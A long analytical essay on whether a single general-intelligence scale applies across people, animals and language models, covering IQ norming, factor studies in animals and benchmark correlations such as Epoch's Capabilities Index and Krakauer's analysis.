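IQ scores add a further difficulty because they are based on rankings. Testers give the test to a large, representative sample of the population, called the norm group, and rank the results. They assign each rank the score it would have on a bell curve with an average of 100 and, on most modern tests, a standard deviation of 15. Someone who does as well as or better than about 84% of the norm group gets 115.

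| IQ | People who score at least this high |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 2 |
| 115 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 1 in 741 |
| 160 | 1 in about 31,600 |

IQ tests are designed to produce scores that form a bell curve, so we can't infer from the scores that ability itself is distributed that way. *Pathfinder*, which introduces a game-based test of *g*, lists a normal distribution as the first requirement of a good measure. A tester could fit the same ranks to a different curve, which would keep everyone in order but change the gaps between their scores. The gaps from 100 to 115 and from 145 to 160 are both 15 points, but no observation shows that they are equal differences in ability.

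The scores also depend on the group used to set the norms. The adults in Johnson and colleagues' study took the Wechsler test between 1979 and 2000 and averaged 118.5 by the norms of 1955. Performance on IQ tests rose in many countries over the twentieth century, so their average was probably high partly because they were compared with an earlier generation.

An IQ score is based on a person's rank among other people, so it can't measure differences above the best human performance. Even if testers could test all eight billion people alive, the person in first place would get an IQ of about 195, because that is where the bell curve puts one person in eight billion. A machine that beat everyone would rank above that person, but its rank wouldn't show by how much. A second machine that beat the first by a wide margin would have the same rank among people.

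## What studies of animals show

An IQ score gives a person's place among other people, so human tests can't show whether very different minds fit on one scale. Studies of animals come closer to showing this. Researchers have given monkeys, mice, dogs and birds sets of tasks modelled on human test batteries to see whether individuals that do well at one task also do well at the others. They have also compared species to see whether some are more capable in general.

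Whether traits vary together within a species is a separate question from whether they do so across species. Among adult people, ear length is a poor guide to foot length, but across mice, dogs and elephants the two rise together. Conversely, the squirrels with the best memory for places might also be the quickest to open a new kind of box, and the same might be true of people, but the average squirrel could still beat the average person at the first task and lose at the second. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* makes the related point that *g* describes a sample of a population and doesn't measure how general any one agent is. Ability scores estimated in one population aren't properly comparable with scores from another, even if both took the same tests.

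### Individuals within a species

In *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (2009), Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues gave 11 tasks to 22 cotton-top tamarins, small monkeys from South America. In the A-not-B task, an experimenter put cereal behind the same screen five times and then, in full view of the monkey, behind a different one. A monkey that went back to the first screen had failed to overcome a habit. In other tasks the monkeys had to reach round a transparent barrier, tell numbers apart or catch a swinging raisin.

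All 11 tasks loaded positively on a general factor, but the loadings were low, ranging from 0.25 for the swinging raisin to 0.54 for A-not-B. If the tasks have only this factor in common, these loadings imply an average correlation between tasks of about 0.12, compared with about 0.37 for the 42 human tests in Johnson and colleagues' study.

The factor did have some predictive value. When two monkeys scored differently on a task, the one with the higher overall estimate did better 64.5% of the time. Even random scores would give a rate above 50%, because the overall estimates are calculated from the same results they predict. But in 10,000 simulations with random scores, only about 2% produced a higher rate than the real data.

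Louis Matzel and his colleagues have done the most sustained work on mice, using five learning tasks that depend on different skills and motives. In their first study, published in 2003, they tested 56 mice on tasks that included finding a platform hidden under water and tracking down food by smell. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) report in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* that the first factor accounted for 38–43% of the variance across several of these experiments. Hunger drives some of the tasks and fear drives others, so a few very hungry mice couldn't produce the whole pattern.

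Flaim and Blaisdell's own experiment had a less clear result. They gave 22 pigeons four tasks that tested learning, memory, flexibility and reaction time. In the flexibility task, one of two coloured circles led to food, and the experimenters repeatedly switched which one. The correlations between tasks fell into two clusters, and pigeons with faster reactions tended to do worse on one of the memory measures. When they left out reaction time, all the remaining measures loaded positively on the first component.

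Flaim and Blaisdell left it out because they couldn't separate the time a pigeon took to decide from the time it took to move. Even then, the learning task had a loading of only about 0.2. The birds were also between 1 and 18 years old, and the older ones tended to be slower and to learn less quickly, so some of the correlations may reflect age. They acknowledge that their sample was too small for firm conclusions.

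Bognár, Turcsán and colleagues (2024), in *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*, tested 129 pet dogs on seven tasks, such as following a pointing hand and getting food out of a box whose opening moved. They dropped measures that were unreliable or didn't fit the rest. The five remaining measures formed two groups, problem solving and learning, which correlated at 0.47. A model with a general factor above the two groups fitted the data best. But with only two groups, a general factor adds little to the finding that the groups correlate, and dropping the measures that didn't fit made the researchers more likely to find a common factor.

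Studies of Western Australian magpies show how much the choice of tasks matters. An earlier study gave the birds four tasks about the physical world, and a single component captured 64.6% of the variance. *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task* (Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues, 2024) used three physical tasks and a social one, in which a bird watched a person hide food and then had to find it. Among the 36 magpies that finished all four, the first component captured only 41% of the variance, and the social task loaded mainly on a second component. None of the six correlations between tasks was statistically significant. Blackburn and colleagues describe a similar disagreement about mice, in which another laboratory gave 60 mice six cognitive tests and found three separate components.

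Researchers also disagree about whether chimpanzees have a general factor of intelligence. Esther Herrmann and colleagues reported in 2010 on 106 chimpanzees and 105 young children who attempted the same 15 tasks. The chimpanzees' scores fell into two factors, one for keeping track of where things are and one that mixed physical and social problems. The children's scores fell into three, with separate factors for physical and social problems. In 2014, however, William Hopkins and colleagues tested 99 chimpanzees on much the same tasks, extracted a general factor and estimated that genes accounted for about half of the variation in it.

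These results conflict less than they seem to, because Herrmann and colleagues asked which grouping of tasks fitted the data best, while Hopkins and colleagues asked how well one summary score captured the differences between animals. A summary score can be useful and heritable even when the tasks divide into groups, as they do in human tests.

### What the percentages hide

Writers often compare these animal results with the 40–50% of variance that a general factor captures in people. But the first component's share is larger when there are fewer tasks, and animal batteries are short. The first component always captures at least as much variance as a plain average of the scores would. From this it follows that, if the first component captures a share *s* of the variance across *n* tasks, the average correlation $\bar r$ between tasks can't be higher than

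$$\bar r \le \frac{ns - 1}{n - 1}$$

The table applies this to several studies. In one of them, *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, Soravia, Ashton and colleagues (2022) gave three tasks to 38 wild pied babblers, which are birds of southern Africa. For the pigeons, the table uses the four measures left after Flaim and Blaisdell removed reaction time.

| Animals | Measures | Share captured by first component | Share if measures were uncorrelated | Highest possible average correlation |
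|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matzel's mice | 5 | 38–43% | 20% | 0.23–0.29 |
| Pigeons | 4 | 44–45% | 25% | 0.25–0.27 |
| Magpies, physical tasks only | 4 | 65% | 25% | 0.53 |
| Magpies, with a social task | 4 | 41% | 25% | 0.22 |
| Pied babblers | 3 | 59.5% | 33% | 0.39 |
| People, Wechsler tests | 11 | 48% | 9% | 0.43 |

The first component accounts for a similar share of the variance in the magpies (41%) and the Wechsler tests (48%), but the highest average correlation consistent with these shares is about half as large for the magpies. The magpies' true average correlation may be lower still, because in a small sample chance alone raises the first component's share, even when the measures are uncorrelated.

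A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, avoids this problem by using the correlations themselves. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, collected 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive abilities in animals. The average was 0.185, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287, which excludes zero. They consider this relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals, and warn that methods such as principal component analysis can give spurious results when applied incorrectly.

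If the correlations between abilities are 0.185, the two examiners who gave triple weight to different halves of a list of ten abilities would disagree about which animal ranks higher in about 17% of pairs, compared with 12% of pairs of people. An overall ranking of monkeys or magpies therefore depends more on the choice of weights than a ranking of people does, but it isn't arbitrary.

Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik's earlier review, *The evolution of general intelligence* (2016), was more favourable than this meta-analysis. They judged recent studies consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but added that researchers still had to check whether the statistical factor measures it, especially in primates. One objection in the 28 commentaries published on the article was that a table of correlations that are all positive isn't evidence of a general intelligence. Thomson's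 bonds and the mutualism model support the same objection for people.

### What can create or hide a general factor

Most animal tests give noisy scores, and noise weakens correlations. Psychologists describe a test's consistency by its reliability, which is 1 if repeated testing always gives the same result and 0 if the scores are pure chance. The correlation we observe between two tests is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

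where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities. If both were 0.5, Poirier and colleagues' average of 0.185 would reflect a true correlation of 0.37. *The repeatability of cognitive performance*, a meta-analysis of 44 studies of 25 species, found that individual animals do differ consistently, but with average repeatabilities of only 0.15 to 0.28. At 0.28 the same correction would give a true correlation of 0.66, which is higher than the typical correlation between human tests. A correction this large is very uncertain, so the low average can't tell us whether animals' abilities are nearly independent or whether the tests are just poor.

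Other problems push the correlations up. A hungry, bold animal will approach every apparatus sooner and keep trying for longer, so it may do well on every food-rewarded task without being cleverer. Blackburn and colleagues checked for this by recording each magpie's weight, its foraging and how quickly it approached a task, and none of these predicted its scores. In dogs, however, the general factor correlated with how active a dog was in an unfamiliar room and how strongly it preferred a new object to a familiar one. Curiosity could help a dog solve problems, but it could also just make the dog willing to take part.

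Age can have the same effect, because old animals may get worse at everything. A single component captured 48% of the variance in six tasks given to rhesus monkeys, but that study was designed to trace how monkeys decline with age. When Bognár and colleagues removed the effect of age statistically, the share of variance captured by their first factor fell only from 30.0% to 28.1%.

The tasks may also be too similar. Many of them require an animal to learn that a colour or a place leads to food, whether the experimenter calls the task learning, flexibility or memory, so a battery that appears to cover three domains might mostly test one skill. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems* tested pheasants only on problems of this kind, in which the birds learned to choose one of two colours and then had to learn to choose the other. One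 factor explained 36% of the variance, close to the share in Matzel's first mouse study, but the pheasants' factor could only reflect skill at one kind of learning.

Animals that do well on one of these closely related tasks sometimes do badly on the other. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* (Rochais, Schradin and Pillay, 2023) lists studies of Indian mynas and Florida scrub-jays in which the birds that learned a rule fastest tended to be the slowest to learn its reverse. Holding on firmly to what it has learned may help a bird with the first task and hinder it with the second.

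Human *g* predicts success at school and at work, but the evidence is mixed on whether animals' general scores predict anything outside the tests. Rochais and colleagues tested 143 wild striped mice and found that particular skills, such as problem solving, predicted survival, while a composite score did not. Soravia and colleagues found that babblers with higher general scores raised fewer young each year. These studies can't show whether an animal's general score measures a real ability that does more harm than good in some environments, or nothing that matters to the animal's life.

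### Ranking species

Early comparative psychologists often ranked species as steps towards humans. In 1965, for example, M. E. Bitterman compared fish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys on tasks such as repeated reversal learning, in which the experimenter keeps swapping which of two choices brings food. Rats improved from one reversal to the next but his fish did not, so he described the other animals' behaviour as rat-like or fish-like.

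William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell attacked this practice in a 1969 article on the *scala naturae*, or ladder of nature, an ancient ranking of living things from lowest to highest. Living fish aren't the ancestors of living rats, and rats aren't the ancestors of monkeys. All are tips of a branching tree, so a line from fish to rat to monkey doesn't trace the evolution of any species. Kelly relies on the same argument.

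This is a sound objection to treating a ranking of living species as a history of intelligence, but researchers may still be able to rank those species by ability, as they can rank cheetahs and tortoises by speed.

In the 1980s Euan Macphail proposed as a null hypothesis, a claim to hold until evidence overturns it, that all vertebrates apart from humans are equally intelligent. He thought humans were an exception because of language. When a species fails at a task, he argued, the cause might be its eyesight, its way of moving or how much it wants the reward. Consistent with this, later experimenters got fish to improve over repeated reversals by changing the procedure. Testing against his hypothesis is a useful discipline, but the hypothesis is very hard to refute, because a defender can always suggest another difference in eyesight or motivation that nobody has ruled out.

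Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, combined published experiments on many primate genera (groups of closely related species) to test whether differences in performance between genera were limited to particular types of experiment or held across all of them. A genus that only had better hands or sharper eyes should do well on tasks that depend on hands or eyes and be average on the rest. No genus stood out on particular types of task, but genera differed significantly in overall performance, and great apes did better than other primates.

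In this analysis, the overall scores of two genera correctly predicted which would do better on a task 85% of the time. Banerjee and colleagues compare this with 64.5% for individual tamarins. If both figures reflect a similar general ability, which is uncertain, primate genera differ in it much more than individual tamarins do. The ranking is still only a tendency across tasks. With an 85% chance on each task, the stronger genus would have only about a 20% chance of doing better on ten tasks in a row, if the results were independent.

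Robert Deaner and colleagues reported in 2007 that whole-brain size predicted these scores better than measures that adjust for body size. In 2011, Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland found a similar pattern in a different kind of evidence. They counted how often scientists had reported five kinds of behaviour in 62 primate species: invention, learning from others, tool use, deception, and getting food out of places such as shells or soil. After they adjusted for how much scientists had studied each species, species that scored high on one behaviour tended to score high on the others. A combined score also correlated with brain volume and with success at laboratory learning tasks. High scores had evolved independently at least four times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and great apes. This fits Hodos and Campbell's evolutionary tree, but the living species at its tips can still be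 ranked by their scores.

Beyond primates, the largest comparison is a 2014 study by Evan MacLean and colleagues, who tested 567 animals from 36 species on self-control. One test was the A-not-B task. In the other, animals learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube, then had to do the same with a transparent tube without bumping into the side. Species with larger brains did better, and total brain size again predicted success better than brain size relative to the body. But two years later Can Kabadayi and colleagues reported that ravens and other members of the crow family did about as well as great apes on the tube task, although their brains are many times smaller. Soravia and colleagues also point out that critics have questioned such barrier tests because past experience and persistence can affect the results. The study also ranks species only on self-control, not on overall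 intelligence.

Kelly is still right that no scientific evidence supports an order among his eight animals, because nobody has tested species as different as a parrot and an octopus on a broad set of fair tasks. He would be wrong about a list of primates only. But the primate studies are much better evidence for an order than for any spacing, so they can't establish the distances between points on Yudkowsky's line.

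### Tasks at which animals beat people

If animals are better than us at some mental tasks, people don't dominate them in the strict sense. Kelly's example is the squirrel that remembers where thousands of acorns are for years. In a classic 1991 experiment, Lucia Jacobs and Emily Liman tested squirrels' memory on a much smaller scale. Each grey squirrel buried ten hazelnuts in an outdoor arena and came back two, four or twelve days later. The squirrels found more nuts at their own sites than at nearby sites that other squirrels had used, so they were remembering places and not relying only on smell. That is good evidence of memory, but it doesn't show that a squirrel can do something no person could.

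Clark's nutcracker, a North American relative of the crow, is a stronger case. A single bird can bury tens of thousands of pine seeds in an autumn, in several thousand places, and live on them through the winter. In laboratory tests by Russell Balda and Alan Kamil, nutcrackers found their stores more often than chance would predict even nine months after burying them. Few people could match this without notes or a map. But people can train themselves to remember a great deal, and in 2015 Rajveer Meena recited 70,000 digits of pi from memory. Nobody has tested people on the nutcracker's task after a lifetime of practice, so although the birds are far better at it than an untrained person, we don't know whether a trained person could match them.

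A chimpanzee called Ayumu shows why practice matters. In an experiment that Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa published in 2007, five numerals appeared briefly at scattered positions on a touchscreen and then turned into white squares, which the player had to touch in the order of the numerals they had replaced. Ayumu, then five years old, got about 80% of trials right whether the numerals stayed visible for 650 milliseconds or only 210, which is too short for the eyes to move around the screen. University students matched him at 650 milliseconds but fell to about 40% at 210.

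Unlike the students, Ayumu had trained on similar tasks for a long time. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns reported that people matched Ayumu's accuracy once they had practised. In 2010 Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson reported that two students, after adequate practice, substantially outperformed him. They concluded there was no evidence that chimpanzees have a better memory of this kind than humans. Russell's claim that chimpanzees probably beat us at short-term memory has therefore lost its main support, and the nutcracker's memory for places would serve his argument better.

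These cases also weaken the sceptics' view a little. Many animals have senses that we lack, but convincing examples of animals that reason, plan or remember better than a trained person are rare. Food-storing birds have an unusually large hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory for places, which suggests that evolution improved one ability that the birds needed for their way of life.

### Individual ability and accumulated culture

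People have far more power than any other animal, but a 2007 study by Herrmann and colleagues casts doubt on using that power to measure how much more intelligent each of us is. The study compared 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On physical tasks, such as tracking hidden food, comparing quantities and using a stick as a tool, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right and the orangutans 59%. On social tasks, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze, the children got about 74% right and the two ape species about half that.

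Herrmann and colleagues call their explanation the cultural intelligence hypothesis. On this view, children have a special early skill at learning from other people, rather than being born with more of every ability. This skill lets them acquire the rest of what their society knows, including ways to reason about the physical world.

The comparison has weaknesses. The children were toddlers and most of the apes were much older, so equal scores don't mean that adult humans and adult apes have equal abilities. Every experimenter was human, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage, especially on social tasks, because a chimpanzee might learn more from another chimpanzee than from a human stranger.

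Lewis Dean and colleagues avoided this second problem in 2012 by letting groups learn from their own members. They gave groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with three stages. Each stage required the solution to the one before and released a better reward. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage, and no capuchin reached it. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The children showed one another what to do, copied each other and shared their rewards, and those who did so more got further. The chimpanzees and capuchins hardly did any of this.

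Accumulated culture matters because no individual could work out most of what people know. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the example of Robert Burke and William Wills, who crossed Australia in 1860–61 and were stranded on the way back at Cooper Creek, where Aboriginal people lived comfortably. The explorers ate flour from the same fern as the local people, but they didn't prepare it by the local method, which removes a substance that destroys vitamin B1. Both men died. They were as intelligent as the people around them but lacked the knowledge those people had built up over many generations.

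Individual ability still matters. A chimpanzee brought up in a human family doesn't become an engineer, so something about individual human brains lets us absorb culture. Reader, Hager and Laland also found that primate species that learn more from others tend to invent more and use more tools, so we can't neatly separate social learning from the rest of intelligence. Most plausibly, a difference between individual humans and chimpanzees made culture possible, and culture then produced most of the difference in power.

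The timing supports this. People with brains about as large as ours lived more than 100,000 years before chimpanzees became endangered. The main changes in between were in the number of people and in the tools and knowledge they inherited. We can therefore learn little from the position of chimpanzees today about how much power a given advantage in individual intelligence brings. Someone who argues that a machine slightly cleverer than us would control us as we control chimpanzees needs to explain where the machine would get the equivalent of our culture. Part of the answer may be that developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, so such a machine would start with much of our culture.

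## Whether the abilities of language models rise together

Developers and outside researchers score nearly every new language model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as exam questions, programming jobs or puzzles. If we treat the models as test-takers, we can calculate the same correlations between tests that psychologists calculate for people. These correlations show whether models that score higher in mathematics also tend to score higher in programming and law.

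### The first studies

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes the earliest attempt, which Ryan Burnell and colleagues published in 2023. They analysed the scores of 29 models, released between June 2021 and January 2023, on 34 tasks from a public collection called HELM. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They settled on three factors, which they labelled comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text).

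The three factors weren't independent. Comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43. It also correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. The factors fitted the scores poorly by the usual standards, as Burnell and colleagues expected with so few models.

In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac used a much larger sample from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the model-sharing company Hugging Face. Removing near-duplicates reduced the sample from 3,862 models to 591. They could not get an acceptable fit when they grouped the benchmarks into broad abilities like those in Carroll's hierarchy. A simpler statistical model did fit, with one general factor behind every benchmark and a narrower one for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. The benchmarks' loadings on the general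 factor averaged 0.81, and it accounted for about 66% of the variance.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that Ilić and Gignac preferred to call this achievement rather than intelligence, because the scores mostly reflected acquired knowledge and gave little evidence of an ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

### Larger and newer samples

Later studies also found that the correlations are nearly all positive. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared more than a dozen benchmarks, every pair of which had at least five models in common. The median rank correlation, which compares the order of the models and ignores the gaps between their scores, was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks from the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories. A model's rank in coding is therefore a fairly good guide to its rank in mathematics.

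In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor.

Kearns compared the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 tasks from a single benchmark of hard puzzles, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. The correlation between scores on two tasks averaged 0.64. It ranged from 0.11, between a task about sport and one about working out who is lying, to 0.93, between two tasks about looking up details in a list.

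| Test-takers | Number | Tests | Average correlation between tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Johnson and colleagues) | 436 | 42 | 0.37 |
| Models (Burnell and colleagues) | 29 | 34 | 0.56 |
| Models (Kearns) | 4,395 | 19 | 0.64 |
| Models (Ilić and Gignac) | 591 | 12 | 0.73 |
| Models (Haznitrama and colleagues) | 156 | 10 | about 0.75, from the loadings |

On this evidence, one number summarises differences between language models better than it summarises differences between people. Suppose again that two examiners give triple weight to different halves of a list of ten abilities. If models' abilities correlate at 0.73, the examiners will disagree about which model ranks higher in only 6% of pairs, compared with 12% of pairs of people. The sceptics' objection that any total depends on arbitrary weights therefore has little force for most pairs of models.

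It has more force for models that rank close together. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, estimated a general factor for more than 4,000 models on the same leaderboard, adjusting for influences such as who submitted each model. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard's. About 90% of the models in the leaderboard's top 1% were also in the top 10% on the general factor, but only one was in the top 1%.

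Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of benchmarks created since 2023. The first component captured about half the variance, and its weights were all positive and fairly similar. Compared with components from random data of the same shape, the first was far larger than chance would produce, the second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise. Epoch filled in the many missing scores from the five most similar models, so these figures are approximate.

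Models that scored high on the second component were good at operating computers and doing office tasks by themselves, but worse at understanding video and at very hard mathematics. The post's author couldn't name this combination until a colleague said, "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on this component were all Claude models, made by Anthropic, and the five lowest were all made by OpenAI. A single total score hides this difference, which would matter to someone choosing between the two companies' models.

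### How Epoch turns many benchmarks into one score

Epoch also publishes a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combined 39 benchmarks when the post on "Claudiness" appeared. Epoch explains that no single benchmark can track progress for long, because two models of very different ability can both score 0% if they are too weak for it, or both score 100% if they are strong enough. The ECI links easy benchmarks to hard ones through models tested on both.

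The method assumes that each model has one number for its capability, $C_m$, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, $D_b$, and a slope, $a_b$. The expected score is a logistic (S-shaped) function of the slope times the gap between capability and difficulty:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b\,(C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score rises as capability increases. For multiple-choice tests, the curve has to start at the score a model would get by guessing, not at zero.

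Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a hard one has a difficulty of 4, both with a slope of 1. The formula gives these scores for three invented models.

| Model's capability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5% |
| 3 | 95% | 27% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% |

The two stronger models get nearly the same score on the easy benchmark but clearly different scores on the hard one. We can also compare models that have never taken the same test. A model that scores 73% on the easy benchmark has a capability of 1, and a model that scores 73% on the hard one has a capability of 5. In practice, nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties or slopes beforehand, so a computer searches for the values that together best reproduce all the observed scores.

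Predicted scores depend only on the gap between capability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the scores unchanged. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes also leaves them unchanged. The zero and the unit are therefore conventions, as they are in Celsius. Epoch AI sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. The ratio of these numbers doesn't show that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

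Epoch does claim that differences are meaningful, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. That would make the ECI an interval scale. But the claim depends on the choice of a logistic curve. Suppose we replace each capability $C$ with $c = e^C$ and each difficulty $D$ with $d = e^D$. The formula becomes

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{c^{a}}{c^{a} + d^{a}}$$

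and it predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark. Our three models, which stood at 1, 3 and 5, now stand at about 2.7, 20 and 148. They were evenly spaced before, and now the last gap is more than seven times the first. No benchmark result could tell us which spacing is right. The scores support the order of the models, while the equal steps come from a choice of curve, much as the spacing of IQ scores comes from the choice of a bell curve.

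This affects how we describe the pace of progress. When the ECI launched, Epoch estimated that a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. If this held, steady growth in the ECI would mean exponential growth in the time horizon, and both descriptions would be equally correct.

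Epoch hopes to use its method to detect when AI systems start to speed up AI research, and in simulations the method could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within two or three months. A sudden doubling would still show up if we smoothly rescaled the axis, because the rescaling multiplies the speeds just before and just after the change by the same amount. But a gradual acceleration can appear or disappear when we rescale the axis.

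The ECI also can't prove that models have a single general ability, because its formula assumes one. Epoch calls this assumption over-simplified and notes that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its field. The evidence that the assumption is roughly right is the ECI's correlation with the individual benchmarks, which has a median of 0.90 and ranges from 0.46 to 0.96. Some of this agreement is guaranteed, because the ECI is calculated from those benchmarks.

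### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, asks whether the general factor has changed as models have improved. He collected published scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025, but more than half of the scores were missing. Only 19 models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programming tasks and graduate-level science. Among these 19 models, the first principal component captured 90% of the variance. It would capture about 50% if the five benchmarks correlated at about 0.37, as human tests do.

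Much of this correlation could come from the passage of time. If we gave reading, arithmetic and long-jump tests to children aged 4 to 14, the scores would correlate strongly, because older children are better at all three. A language model's release date plays the same role as a child's age. In Krakauer's data, release date alone accounts for 47% of the variance in school arithmetic scores and 72% in graduate science scores. Scores on the two benchmarks would therefore correlate at about 0.58 (√(0.47 × 0.72)) even if nothing else connected them.

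To remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance above or below the line, which shows whether it did better or worse than expected for its date. The correlations between these distances were all still positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component captured 77% of the variance. So release dates inflate the general factor but don't create it. However, the line doesn't account for differences in developers' spending, which may be large even between models released in the same month.

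He then split the models by period, using four benchmarks (without graduate science) because more models had complete scores.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets this as the rise and fall of a general factor. In his account, the leading developers all once relied on bigger networks and more data, so their models improved at everything together. Developers then began to specialise, with some building models that reason at length before answering and others giving models tools such as code interpreters.

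The fall to 64% is very weak evidence for this, because it depends on four models. Four models can differ in only three independent ways, so at most three components can share the variance, and chance will make the shares unequal. By my calculation from random scores, the first component of four unrelated benchmarks would on average explain roughly 60% of the variance. Krakauer acknowledges that no significance test is possible with so few models and calls the result descriptive.

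The decline from 92% to 80% is better supported, though it compares only eight models with seven. Specialisation could explain it, but so could the benchmarks. When most new models score near the top of a test, the differences between them are small, and accidents such as wrongly marked questions account for more of those differences. The correlations then fall even if the models' abilities are as closely linked as before. Krakauer himself points out that a benchmark stops being informative when models approach its maximum score.

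His other tests give little sign of a breakdown. When he added models one at a time in order of release, the first component on four benchmarks always explained at least 90% of the variance. In the seven analyses that had enough models, he also compared his components with those from shuffled data and never found a significant second factor. He emphasizes a "rotation" in the general factor, a change in the weights of the five benchmarks, when DeepSeek V3 joined the sample. The rotation was 6.4 degrees, where 0 would mean identical weights and 90 completely unrelated ones, so the weights hardly changed.

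Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs. After he removed the first component from the scores, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. He concludes that models gain one ability partly at the expense of another. But the subtraction itself makes the correlations negative. The first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's five remainders add up to nearly zero, and a model with positive remainders on some benchmarks must have negative ones on others. If the remainders vary by the same amount on every benchmark, their average correlation must be about −1/4, which is almost what he found.

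Hardy and colleagues have better evidence of a trade-off. They estimated the general factor together with the skills specific to each benchmark. Compared with what their general level would predict, models tuned to follow instructions did much better on a test of following instructions and worse on a test of looser, "soft" reasoning. This is an association among models that people happened to submit, so it doesn't prove that the tuning caused the loss.

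### Size and training data

Larger models tend to do better at most things, so size, like release date, could produce correlations. Kearns tested this by estimating how well a model of each size should do on each task, then correlating the differences between actual and estimated performance. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 62% to 49% (from 11.70 to 9.34 out of 19). With a correlation of 0.48, our two examiners would disagree on about 10% of pairs of models, still slightly less often than for people.

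Kearns suspects that the general factors in earlier studies mostly reflect model size. A conventional analysis of his data gave one factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks share. When he let size influence the factors and re-expressed the scores to allow for S-shaped growth, he got two factors instead, which accounted for 41% and 36%. Re-expressing the scores without including size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so the change came mostly from how he expressed the scores. Both factors still rose with size.

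Hardy and colleagues found that the general factor rises strongly and consistently with model size, while most benchmark-specific skills barely change. The main exception was a test of broad knowledge, on which larger models did better than their general level would predict. Many of the 4,000 entries in the sample are modified copies of the same few base models, so there are fewer than 4,000 independent test-takers. The researchers adjusted for this by accounting for who had submitted each entry.

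Size could explain much of the general factor without making the factor an illusion. If enlarging a network improves it at nearly everything, then size is a cause of general ability, as brain size may partly be in people, and one number still describes the result well. The explanation matters more for prediction, because a factor that depends on size gives us no reason to expect broad improvement from training a network on one skill without enlarging it.

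Krakauer also names shared training data as a possible cause, since developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text. Data that every model shares can't explain why some models beat others, but differences in the amount or quality of the data could. Internet text covers many subjects, including mathematics, law and programming, so a model that learns from more of it, or from a better selection, will probably improve in all of them. This resembles Thomson's account of *g*, in which tests correlate because they draw on the same pool of small processes. Krakauer didn't test the idea directly, which would require training models of the same size on different mixtures of text.

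Cheating, deliberate or not, could have a similar effect. A model trained on a benchmark's questions will score too high on it, and a developer who is careless about one benchmark may be careless about all of them. Epoch reports some evidence that makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, optimise more aggressively for benchmarks. The studies by Ilić and Gignac, Kearns, and Hardy and colleagues all used a leaderboard of open models, so some of their correlations may reflect how hard developers tried to raise benchmark scores.

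### One ability, or many that developers pay for

Epoch's post on "Claudiness" describes two possible worlds in which models would have the benchmark scores we see. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each takes separate work. The abilities still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers fund work on all of them.

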